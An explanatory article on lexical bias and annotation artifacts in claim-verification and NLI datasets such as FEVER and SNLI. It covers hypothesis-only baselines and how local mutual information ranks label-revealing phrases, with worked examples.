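# Lexical bias and annotation artifacts in claim-verification datasets, and their detection with local mutual information

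## Claim verification and the problem of labels that show in the wording

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a given body of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Researchers train and compare systems on large datasets in which human annotators have labelled each claim with the correct answer. In several of these datasets, the wording of a claim predicts its label, so a system can score well without consulting the evidence. This dependence of labels on words is called lexical bias. For example, annotators tend to use "not" far more often in false claims than in true ones, and a system can learn to answer "refuted" whenever the word appears.

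### A claim, its evidence and the labels

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is the standard example. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, asked annotators to write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then, in a separate step, to check each claim against Wikipedia. The resulting dataset contains 185,445 claims. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place "in the most populous county in the USA". Verifying it requires two sentences, one from the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which locates them in Los Angeles County, and one from the county's own page, which ranks it first in the country by population. The annotators recorded both sentences as evidence and labeled the claim SUPPORTS.

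A claim is labeled REFUTES when the sentences give a reader stronger reason to think it false than true. For example, "Schindler's List received no awards" is refuted because the film's page mentions seven Academy Awards. NOT ENOUGH INFO covers claims that nothing in Wikipedia settles either way, and annotators had to use it even where common sense might suggest another label. Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore advised annotators to choose NOT ENOUGH INFO unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a sentence about Canada denying her citizenship.

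FEVER does not use TRUE and FALSE as label names because Wikipedia is only one of the sources worth considering. Its labels describe how a claim relates to a particular set of sentences, so a true claim can still be labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

### The same form in natural language inference

Claim verification closely resembles an older task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a system gets a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the best-known NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was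 definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false.

| | Claim verification | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Text to judge | claim | hypothesis |
| Text to judge it against | evidence | premise |
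| The second text establishes the first | SUPPORTS | entailment |
| The second text rules out the first | REFUTES | contradiction |
| Neither | NOT ENOUGH INFO | neutral |

An NLI premise comes with its hypothesis and is usually a single sentence, whereas a claim-verification system typically has to search a large collection of documents for evidence. Once the system has found some sentences, the remaining step is an NLI problem, and Thorne and colleagues used a model that had done well on SNLI for this step. The claim corresponds to the hypothesis, so a method for finding bias in hypotheses works on claims with almost no change.

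### Why the label belongs to the pair

Some claims change their label depending on the evidence. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned questions people had typed into a search engine into nearly 11,000 claims, and had annotators check them against whole Wikipedia articles, section by section. One claim put the legal drinking age at 18, which a section on the United Kingdom supports and a section on the United States refutes. In 15% of cases, a claim had both supporting and refuting sections, typically because the answer varied with place or time.

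*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until she won one in July 2019. A system that checks the claim against her Wikipedia page should change its answer once an editor updates the page, but a system that relies on the words "failed to" will give the same answer before and after, and will be right one of those times by luck.

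*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) defines an item as a claim c, a set of evidence E and a label y, and treats NOT ENOUGH INFO as a property of the pair (c, E), not of c alone. FEVER does not fit this definition neatly, because its annotators recorded no evidence for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, and anyone training a classifier on those claims has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried using a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia, and also a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. For about a quarter of the training claims, then, researchers added the evidence after annotation.

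A few claims need no evidence under any definition, because they are tautologies or contradict themselves. Thorne and colleagues found 11 of these in a sample of 961 mistakes by their own system. For nearly all other claims, someone who sees only the claim and knows nothing about its subject should be unable to tell the label.

### How a claim gives its label away

The FEVER claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is labeled REFUTES because the evidence is a sentence about his 13 seasons as the team's point guard. A reader who has never heard of basketball couldn't tell from the claim alone that it is false, but after seeing a few thousand FEVER claims with their labels, they could reasonably guess REFUTES from the words "did not".

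To show that guessing a label from the claim's wording is not verification, Schuster and colleagues invented different evidence, in which Johnson "played for the Giants and no other team". With this evidence, the correct label is SUPPORTS, but a system that relies on "did not" still answers REFUTES because the claim is unchanged. Negated claims can be true, as "Magic Johnson did not play for the Giants" is. Negation is associated with false claims in the dataset because annotators often wrote them by negating true ones.

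Measuring the tie is a matter of counting. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words, and a bigram is a run of two. The Magic Johnson claim has eight words and therefore seven bigrams, among them "Magic Johnson", "did not" and "the Lakers". For any n-gram one can ask what share of its occurrences fall in claims with a certain label. That share is the conditional label probability, p(l|w), where l is the label and w the n-gram. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, estimate it by simple division:

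p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The ratio is the number of times w occurs with label l divided by the number of times w occurs at all. Schuster and colleagues got 0.83 for "did not" and REFUTES in FEVER's training data.

Whether 0.83 is high depends on the base rate, p(l), which is the share of the data that carries label l. FEVER's training set has 80,035 claims labelled SUPPORTS, 29,775 labelled REFUTES and 35,639 labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the base rate of REFUTES is about 20%. The presence of "did not" raises the probability of that label from 20% to 83%. The same 0.83 would be much less striking for SUPPORTS, since 55% of the training claims carry that label.

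A cue is a word or phrase whose presence shifts the probability of a label in this way. Cues need not be negative. In a talk on their paper, Schuster and colleagues used the claim "There has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park", where "at least one" makes SUPPORTS more likely.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term annotation artifact for patterns that arise because the framing of a writing task affects the sentences people write. In one of its examples from SNLI, the premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the crowd worker who had to contradict it wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A person who read both sentences would also label the pair a contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example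 incorrect. The problem is that, across the dataset, too many contradictions contain "not" and too few of the other hypotheses do.

### How much the claim gives away

No single phrase occurs in more than a fraction of the claims. To measure how well all the patterns in the claims together predict the label, researchers train a claim-only classifier, an ordinary text classifier trained and tested without the evidence. Poliak and colleagues proposed the NLI version, a hypothesis-only classifier, as a routine check on new datasets. They argued that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. If it does, a model given only one of them should do no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label.

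Their hypothesis-only classifier reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On a pronoun-resolution dataset it scored 49.95%, exactly the baseline, so it had found nothing useful in those hypotheses. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone and got 61.7%. The baseline was 33.3% because FEVER's development set, unlike its training set, has the same number of claims for each label.

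The accuracy of a claim-only classifier should be compared with the baseline of always guessing the most frequent label. On FEVER, a BERT classifier with three labels reached 61.7%, about 28 points above that baseline. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their claims from search queries, also with BERT and three labels, and got 62.2%. This was less than 2 points above the baseline, because 60.5% of their items carried the most frequent label.

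The best system on FEVER at the time used evidence but scored only 8 points higher than the claim-only BERT. This gap understates the value of evidence, because the system had to find its evidence first and often failed to. When Thorne and Vlachos (2020) gave BERT the evidence sentences directly in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, it reached 86.9%. Evidence therefore helps a good deal when a model has the right sentences, but a model without any can still score about 60%.

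### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. In claim verification, a high score indicates skill at checking claims against evidence only to the extent that a system cannot find the right label without that evidence.

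FEVER and similar benchmarks are still widely used to evaluate models that check whether a text agrees with its sources, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*. Recent systems reportedly reach near-human accuracy on them. In practice, users will give such a model claims by writers other than the benchmark's, and in those claims "did not" may have no connection with falsehood.

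FEVER's official scoring rule offers some protection because it counts a SUPPORTS or REFUTES answer only if the system also returns a correct set of evidence sentences. But a system can return the right sentences and still take its answer from the claim. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, studied a joint score of this kind on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables. They kept their trained models' answers fixed and changed only the evidence given to the scorer. The score rose from 32.4 to 40.3 because the new evidence was better, even though the models had not used it to reach their answers.

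A model may also label a claim correctly without evidence by using facts retained from training. "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" contains no telltale phrase, yet BERT can label it correctly from the claim alone, as Schuster and colleagues showed in their talk. BERT learned from Wikipedia and may have retained the date. Newer models have retained far more. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every language model tested beat chance on every dataset when given only the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world fact-checks. The model labeled 81.0% of the sample correctly from the claims alone and 87.3% with the dataset's own evidence, a difference of only four claims out of 63. Evidence did affect its labels, since its accuracy fell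 to 38.1% when it was given passages from a simple keyword search.

An accuracy of 81% like this one could come from cues in the wording, from memorized knowledge or from both, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Poliak and colleagues were more willing to excuse the use of world knowledge, because it may be part of understanding language, than the use of irregularities learned from a dataset. A model that relies on either is not checking the claim against evidence. Counting phrases can expose the irregularities, but it is a poor way to find out what a model has memorized.

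## How writing tasks tie words to labels

Most of the irregularities that phrase counts reveal arose when annotators wrote the sentences. The people who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and claims for FEVER worked quickly and to instructions, and many of them found the same shortcuts.

### One premise, three boxes to fill

Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers for SNLI through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The form had one text box for each label, so the labels came out balanced. The researchers let workers write new sentences because they wanted richer examples than those in earlier datasets, which were made by editing existing sentences under tight rules. They set no minimum length, and most hypotheses were around seven words long, about as short as they could be while still giving a clear answer.

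In this design, workers get the label before they write the sentence. A worker who needs a false sentence about a caption can write one that would be false of almost any caption, such as that the people in it are asleep. For a caption about a man inspecting a uniform, one worker wrote "The man is sleeping." The researchers had to warn workers against submitting the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done.

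*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a somewhat smaller but more varied successor that kept the same method. It replaced the photo captions with sentences from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Its 387 annotators again wrote one sentence per label, producing 433,000 pairs. In one premise, from a phone call, the speaker recalled that someone else had noticed something and that it was really funny. The annotator's contradiction was "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all."

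### The habits behind each label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in both datasets by how closely they were tied to each label. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much a word raises the chance of a label, and smoothed the counts heavily to keep rare words from filling the top of the ranking.

Entailed hypotheses contained generic nouns, such as "animal" where the premise had a dog and "instrument" where it had a guitar. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and removed people's gender. When a caption described men and boys playing frisbee on grass, a worker wrote "People play frisbee outdoors." The word "outside" appeared in 8.0% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses. Workers could safely generalize like this because a vaguer version of a true sentence is still true.

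To write a neutral hypothesis, workers had to add something plausible that the premise neither stated nor ruled out. They often added a modifier ("tall", "sad", "popular"), a superlative ("favorite", "most") or a reason. "Because" appeared in 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses. An SNLI example in Gururangan and colleagues' poster says of a group of excited female athletes, "They are huddled together because they are working together."

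Some contradictions contained negation words. In MultiNLI, "no" appeared in 7.6% of contradictions and "nothing" in 1.4%. In SNLI, "no" appeared in only 1.2%, and workers had other common ways to contradict a premise. "Sleeping" appeared in 3.2% of SNLI contradictions and "cat" in 1.3%, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For a premise about three dogs on a racetrack, one worker wrote "Three cats race on a track."

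Poliak and colleagues found the same habits using a different measure, the conditional probability of a label given a word. In SNLI hypotheses, 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". Of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction, three were about sleep and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") indicated the absence of people or things. They reasoned that Flickr captions mostly describe activities, and that a worker can contradict nearly any activity by writing that the person is asleep. Workers had no incentive to look for a less obvious answer.

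Sentence length also differed by label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers made many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurred in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Length was less strongly related to label in MultiNLI.

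Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words that later marked entailment and omits the number of dogs. Its sample neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues more broadly that annotators' biases come from the instructions dataset creators write. But priming can't fully explain the habits in SNLI, because workers used negation in their contradictions even though the sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains none.

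### What changes when the task changes

Every SNLI worker saw the same example, so the dataset cannot show what they would have written without it. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared five versions of the task. A pool of 19 professional annotators wrote hypotheses for Wikipedia text, producing 8,500 training examples under each version.

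The first version of the task followed MultiNLI and gave writers three empty boxes. The researchers gave them regular feedback to discourage systematic patterns, such as making entailments shorter than contradictions. Average lengths were nearly equal across the three labels, at 10.2 to 10.6 tokens, but the associations between words and labels remained similar to MultiNLI's.

In another version, each box already held a copy of the premise for the annotator to edit. This largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without creating another strong link. One annotator, given a sentence about a standpoint believed to "promote" Deaf people's right to collective space, changed the verb to "demote". When the sentence is already written, swapping one word is about as quick as adding "not".

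The remaining versions pre-filled the boxes with a different but similar sentence, supplied a whole paragraph as the premise, or required a hypothesis that fitted one premise but not a second, similar one. All of them weakened the ties between words and labels at least slightly. Many annotators worked on several versions in turn and had received more feedback by the later ones, which may account for a little of the improvement. But the link between "no" and contradiction evidently depends on the form of the task, not only on how people express disagreement.

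The researchers mainly wanted data for training models that would then learn other language tasks. The version with empty boxes gave the best results for this, although other versions had fewer artifacts.

### Labels from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText for their hypothesis-only classifier, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and bigrams. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% on genres included in its training data and 52.3% on other genres, against baselines of about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

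Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% on SNLI with an even simpler method, a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies together a probability for each word and ignores word order. Poliak and colleagues' neural network, which reads the words in order, scored 69.0%. Single words therefore provide most of the information about the label.

All of these classifiers are from 2018 and weak by current standards, so their scores are useful mainly for showing how well simple methods could predict the labels from the hypothesis alone. Researchers still run the test with newer models. For instance, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, as its hypothesis-only classifier.

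### Easy and hard examples

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether models that are also given the premise use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. They then trained three leading models of the time on the full training data, premises included, and scored them on each part. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the MultiNLI figures are for genres that were in the training data.

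| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Hard | SNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

Each model scored at least 20 points lower on Hard examples than on Easy ones, and results were similar for MultiNLI's unseen genres. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and owed most of their success to the Easy examples. However, Easy examples make up two-thirds of SNLI's test set, so they would supply most of the correct answers even if a model did equally well on both kinds. They supplied about 73% of the first model's correct answers. The models also did far better than chance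 on Hard examples, so they must have used the premise as well. Some Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons other than missing cues, such as an unusual sentence.

To avoid this last problem, Tsuchiya trained two neural networks on ordinary SNLI pairs and removed the premise only at test time, replacing each of its words with a symbol for an unknown word. A model that depended on the premise should then have scored at chance. One network dropped from 76.8% to 54.1% and the other from 81.4% to 48.6%. They still scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the examples that were easy for Naive Bayes, but about 34%, which is chance, on the rest. The networks had thus learned to label pairs from the hypothesis alone, although nobody had trained them to, and they did so when the premise was gone.

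Gururangan and colleagues' first attempts to remove the Easy examples suggested that this would not be a simple remedy. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Easy examples also contain inferences worth learning, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the artifacts across labels instead of trying to remove them.

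### Hypotheses that nobody wrote to order

If the writing task is the cause, datasets built without one should have weaker links between words and labels. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and grouped them by how the hypotheses were produced. In the elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. In the judged datasets, a program or a set of rules produced the pairs and people only labeled them. In the recast datasets, researchers converted annotations from another language task into premise–hypothesis pairs, with little human involvement. The table shows accuracy in percent on test data, or on development data for MultiNLI.

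| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | judged | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | judged | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | recast | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FrameNet Plus | recast | 57.5 | 61.1 |
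| Definite Pronoun Resolution | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

SNLI has the largest gain in points, and three of the five judged datasets show no gain. MPE, whose hypotheses are simplified photo captions, also had no strong giveaway words. The most frequent contradiction word that Poliak and colleagues list for it, "sitting", appeared in contradictions only 51% of the time. They nevertheless saw no general trend by how the datasets were built, and Semantic Proto-Roles is a good reason for caution about inferring one. On that dataset, the classifier closed 61% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with 53% on SNLI, and it beat the best published result for models that saw both sentences.

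The regularities in the recast datasets are different, however. Semantic Proto-Roles contains hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient", which a model can reject because campaigns are not sentient. Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge about the world more than as a flaw in the data. In FrameNet Plus, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentences ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly marked as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly marked as entailed. The program, rather than any writer, seems to have made bad grammar a cue for the label.

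Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, a dataset that comes from the same collection of photo captions and has similar vocabulary and sentence lengths. Workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, whereas SICK's creators derived its sentences from existing ones using handwritten rules. Naive Bayes beat the baseline by 29 points on SNLI but did not improve on it on SICK, where it predicted "neutral" for all but 8 of 4,927 test pairs. Tsuchiya suggests that how the sentences were produced may explain the difference.

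The way the sentences were written may explain the difference, but the two datasets also differ in other ways that make SICK look less biased. The classifier trained on about 549,000 pairs from SNLI and only 4,500 from SICK, and more than half of SICK's pairs are neutral, so always guessing "neutral" is hard to beat. Gururangan and colleagues also cite Lai and Hockenmaier's earlier finding that negation and other lexical features predicted SICK's labels very well. Writing sentences by rule can therefore also tie words to labels, even though Tsuchiya's classifier did not detect this in SICK.

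### FEVER's claims and their mutations

In FEVER, writing claims and labeling them were separate tasks. Annotators did not write claims to fit a label, and Thorne and colleagues did not show the people who labeled a claim which sentence it had come from. The dataset still has lexical bias because of how the annotators produced the claims.

An annotator wrote true claims from a random sentence in the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. Simple paraphrases would have been too easy to verify, so the interface also showed the opening sentence of every page linked from the original. For example, an annotator given a sentence listing India's neighbors could write that India borders the world's most populous country, because the linked page described China that way in 2017. The guidelines ruled out cautious phrases such as "might be".

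The annotator then altered each true claim in up to six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations, and spent up to about a minute on each mutation. The guidelines illustrated the mutations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK." The last column of the table follows from the definition of each mutation.

| Mutation | Example from the guidelines | If the original is true, the new claim is |
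|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | false |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | true or false |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | true or false |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | true or false |
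| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | true |

Negation is the only mutation that always produces a false claim. Two others always produce a true one, and the unaltered claims are also true. This fits the imbalance in FEVER's training set, which has more than two and a half times as many SUPPORTS claims as REFUTES claims.

During trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators had difficulty negating a claim without adding "not". They therefore supplied many more examples and redesigned the interface to show all six mutations at once and highlight any that contained "not".

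These measures discouraged one word, but the task still required a negation. An annotator who avoids "not" can write "never", as the guidelines' example does, and "never" will then accompany false claims just as "not" did. Despite the highlighting, "not" is still closely tied to REFUTES in the finished training set, as the 0.83 for "did not" shows.

### Why false claims are so often negated ones

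An annotator can make the true claim "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" false by changing "played" to "did not play". This takes no knowledge of basketball, since the negation of a true sentence is always false. Changing the team takes more care, because players move between teams and the new claim could also be true. The guidelines include the claim "Barack Obama visited France", which is true.

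The second task makes the difference larger. A claim gets the label REFUTES only if another annotator can find sentences in Wikipedia that refute it. The sentence that the original claim came from usually refutes its negation. A substituted claim needs evidence that excludes the new fact, and FEVER's guidelines were strict about this, as with Shakira's citizenship. By the same logic, a page calling someone an actor does not refute the claim that the person is a lawyer. To refute a claim that someone appeared in a film, an annotator had to show, for example, that the person was born after its release. Annotators must therefore have labeled many false substitutions NOT ENOUGH INFO, so negations make up a larger share of the REFUTES claims.

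Some substitutions did pass, such as the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", which Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020) reproduce in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*. FEVER labels it REFUTES because Wikipedia places the character in American comic books. But a character can appear in both, so an annotator following the guidelines' reasoning about citizenship could just as well have chosen NOT ENOUGH INFO.

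True negative claims had no comparable source. To produce "Magic Johnson did not play for the Giants", an annotator would have to invent a false claim and then negate it, but the mutations started from true claims. Annotators could still produce a true negative claim by rephrasing, or from a Wikipedia sentence that was itself negative, but encyclopedias seldom record what people didn't do.

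## How local mutual information scores a phrase

Thorne and colleagues looked out for "not" because they had seen annotators rely on it. Finding cues that nobody has thought of requires a score that a program can compute for every phrase in the dataset. Schuster and colleagues ranked FEVER's bigrams by local mutual information (LMI), which combines how strongly a phrase is associated with a label with how often the two occur together. The obvious alternative, the conditional label probability p(l|w), works badly for rare phrases. A phrase that occurs only once always has a probability of 1 for the label of its claim, so a ranking by p(l|w) starts with a long list of one-off phrases.

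### The formula

For a phrase w and a label l:

LMI(w,l) = p(w,l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of w and l, the measure Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words. PMI is positive if the phrase makes the label more likely, negative if it makes the label less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

The other factor, p(w,l), is the joint probability of the phrase and the label. It is the chance that a phrase occurrence picked at random from the whole dataset is w in a claim with label l.

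The conditional label probability is count(w,l) / count(w), as before. The other two probabilities also come from counts:

p(w,l) = count(w,l) / N

p(l) = count(l) / N

Here N is the total number of n-gram occurrences in the dataset, which Schuster and colleagues write as |D|. They also divide count(l) by N, so count(l) must be the number of n-gram occurrences in claims with label l, not the number of those claims. Using the proportion of claims with label l would give the same base rate only if the average claim length were the same for every label.

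### From a list of claims to a ranking

Computing LMI for a dataset takes five steps:

1. Convert each claim to lower case, split it into words and list its bigrams.
2. For each bigram and each label, count the occurrences of the bigram in claims with that label. Summing these counts over the labels gives count(w), summing them over the bigrams gives count(l), and summing them over both gives N.
3. Divide the counts to estimate the three probabilities.
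4. Multiply p(w,l) by the logarithm.
5. For each label separately, sort the bigrams from the highest LMI to the lowest.

In *Unit 4* of their statistics course for linguists, Baroni and Evert (2010) note that measures like local mutual information have no theoretical threshold. They suggest taking a fixed number of phrases from the top of the sorted list, such as 100 or 500. Schuster and colleagues print the top ten for each label.

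An invented dataset makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has 10,000 claims of ten bigrams each, so N is 100,000. REFUTES claims make up 20% of the data and SUPPORTS claims the rest, and no bigram occurs twice in the same claim. "Did not" occurs 200 times, 166 of them in REFUTES claims. This gives:

p(w,l) = 166 / 100,000 = 0.00166

p(l|w) = 166 / 200 = 0.83

PMI = ln(0.83 / 0.20) = ln 4.15 = 1.423

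LMI = 0.00166 × 1.423 = 0.002362

The values are so small that they are easier to read in millionths, which makes this one 2,362. The table adds the very common bigram "is a" and a pair of names that occurs only three times. All values are for REFUTES and use natural logarithms.

| Bigram | Occurrences | In REFUTES claims | Share in REFUTES claims | PMI | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
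| did not | 200 | 166 | 0.83 | 1.423 | 2,362 |
| is a | 4,000 | 880 | 0.22 | 0.095 | 839 |
| rare name pair | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.609 | 48 |

Ranking by p(l|w) puts the name pair first, "did not" second and "is a" last. PMI always gives the same order as p(l|w) for a single label, because p(l) is the same for every phrase and the logarithm preserves order. Using PMI instead therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare phrases.

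The name pair's perfect association could easily be due to chance. If a pair is unrelated to the label, the chance that all three of its occurrences fall in REFUTES claims is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Among 1,000 such pairs, about eight would look like perfect cues. LMI moves the name pair to the bottom because three occurrences give a score of only 48 millionths, even at the maximum PMI. A bigram that occurred only in REFUTES claims would need 147 occurrences to score higher than "did not".

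But LMI also ranks "is a" second, although 78% of its occurrences are in SUPPORTS claims and it raises the probability of REFUTES by only two percentage points. Its PMI is less than a tenth that of "did not", but its LMI is more than a third as high because the phrase is so common.

### Observed and expected counts

LMI comes from research on collocations, pairs of words such as "bucket" and "spade" that occur together more often than chance would predict. Schuster and colleagues cite the linguist Stefan Evert's dissertation on word co-occurrence for the measure. Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, defines it as

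local-MI = O · log₂(O/E)

where O is the observed number of times two words occur together and E is the number expected if they were independent. His lecture shows why raw frequency isn't enough. In the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, "is to" occurs 260 times, which makes it one of the more frequent bigrams. But "is" and "to" are both so common that they would be neighbours about 267 times if the words were in random order.

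To apply the measure to claims, one replaces the second word with the label. The expected count is then

E = count(w) × count(l) / N

For "did not" and REFUTES, this is 200 × 20,000 / 100,000 = 40. The full table has four cells, with expected counts in brackets:

| | REFUTES | SUPPORTS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 166 (40) | 34 (160) | 200 |
| all other bigrams | 19,834 (19,960) | 79,966 (79,840) | 99,800 |
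| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio p(l|w)/p(l) is the same as O/E. Writing it out in counts gives count(w,l)/count(w) divided by count(l)/N, which rearranges to count(w,l) × N / (count(w) × count(l)). Since p(w,l) is O/N, it follows that

LMI(w,l) = (1/N) · O · log(O/E)

LMI is therefore Evert's local-MI divided by the size of the dataset. For "did not", O · ln(O/E) is 166 × ln(166/40), or 236.2, and dividing by 100,000 gives the 2,362 millionths given earlier.

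This version of the formula also explains why "is a" ranks high. O · ln(O/E) is never smaller than the surplus, O − E, and the two are roughly equal when O is close to E. "Is a" is expected 800 times in REFUTES claims and occurs 880 times, so its surplus is 80 and O · ln(O/E) is 83.9. A phrase with thousands of occurrences can have a large surplus even if it is almost neutral, whereas the name pair's surplus is only 2.4.

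Local-MI can also rank a common word above a more strongly associated one in real word counts. In the British National Corpus, "the" occurs 832 times near "bucket" and "spade" occurs 31 times. Evert's counts give a local-MI of about 400 for "the" and 290 for "spade". Yet "the" is only 1.4 times as frequent near "bucket" as chance would predict, while "spade" is nearly 700 times as frequent. PMI has the opposite problem and favours rare words. Evert's ten highest-scoring neighbours of "bucket" by PMI include "anti-sweat" and "dippermouth", each of which occurs once.

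### How often common phrases crowd the list

In SNLI, several of the phrases with the highest LMI are common ones. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked the bigrams in SNLI's training hypotheses by LMI. The top bigram for contradiction was "in the", which occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. "Nobody is" came sixth, even though all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions. Given a base rate of about a third, "in the" has roughly 2,900 more occurrences in contradictions than expected, and "nobody is" has roughly 1,200 more. For entailment, the top bigram was "a man", with 37% of its occurrences in entailments, and "is a" was eighth, with 45%.

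Román Jaimes regards phrases such as "in the" as noise, and proposes replacing the count in the formula with its logarithm:

LF-LMI(w,l) = log(count(w,l)) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

LF-LMI stands for Log-Frequency LMI. With this change, "nobody is" becomes the top bigram for contradiction. Five of the top fifteen bigrams now contain an explicit negation, compared with one under LMI, and each of the fifteen has at least 83% of its occurrences in contradictions. In the invented dataset, LF-LMI would be 7.3 for "did not", 1.8 for the name pair and 0.6 for "is a". This moves "is a" to the bottom, but it also puts the name pair above it, although that pair occurs only three times.

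The phrase "in the" has a real but weak connection with contradiction. With 33,127 occurrences, a share of 42% instead of 33% can't plausibly be an accident. LF-LMI also drops "is sitting" from the top fifteen, while LMI ranks it fourth. It occurs 8,039 times, 59% of them in contradictions, and seems to result from workers contradicting captions about activities. LF-LMI is better for finding phrases that almost always occur with one label, and LMI is better for finding associations that affect a large part of the data.

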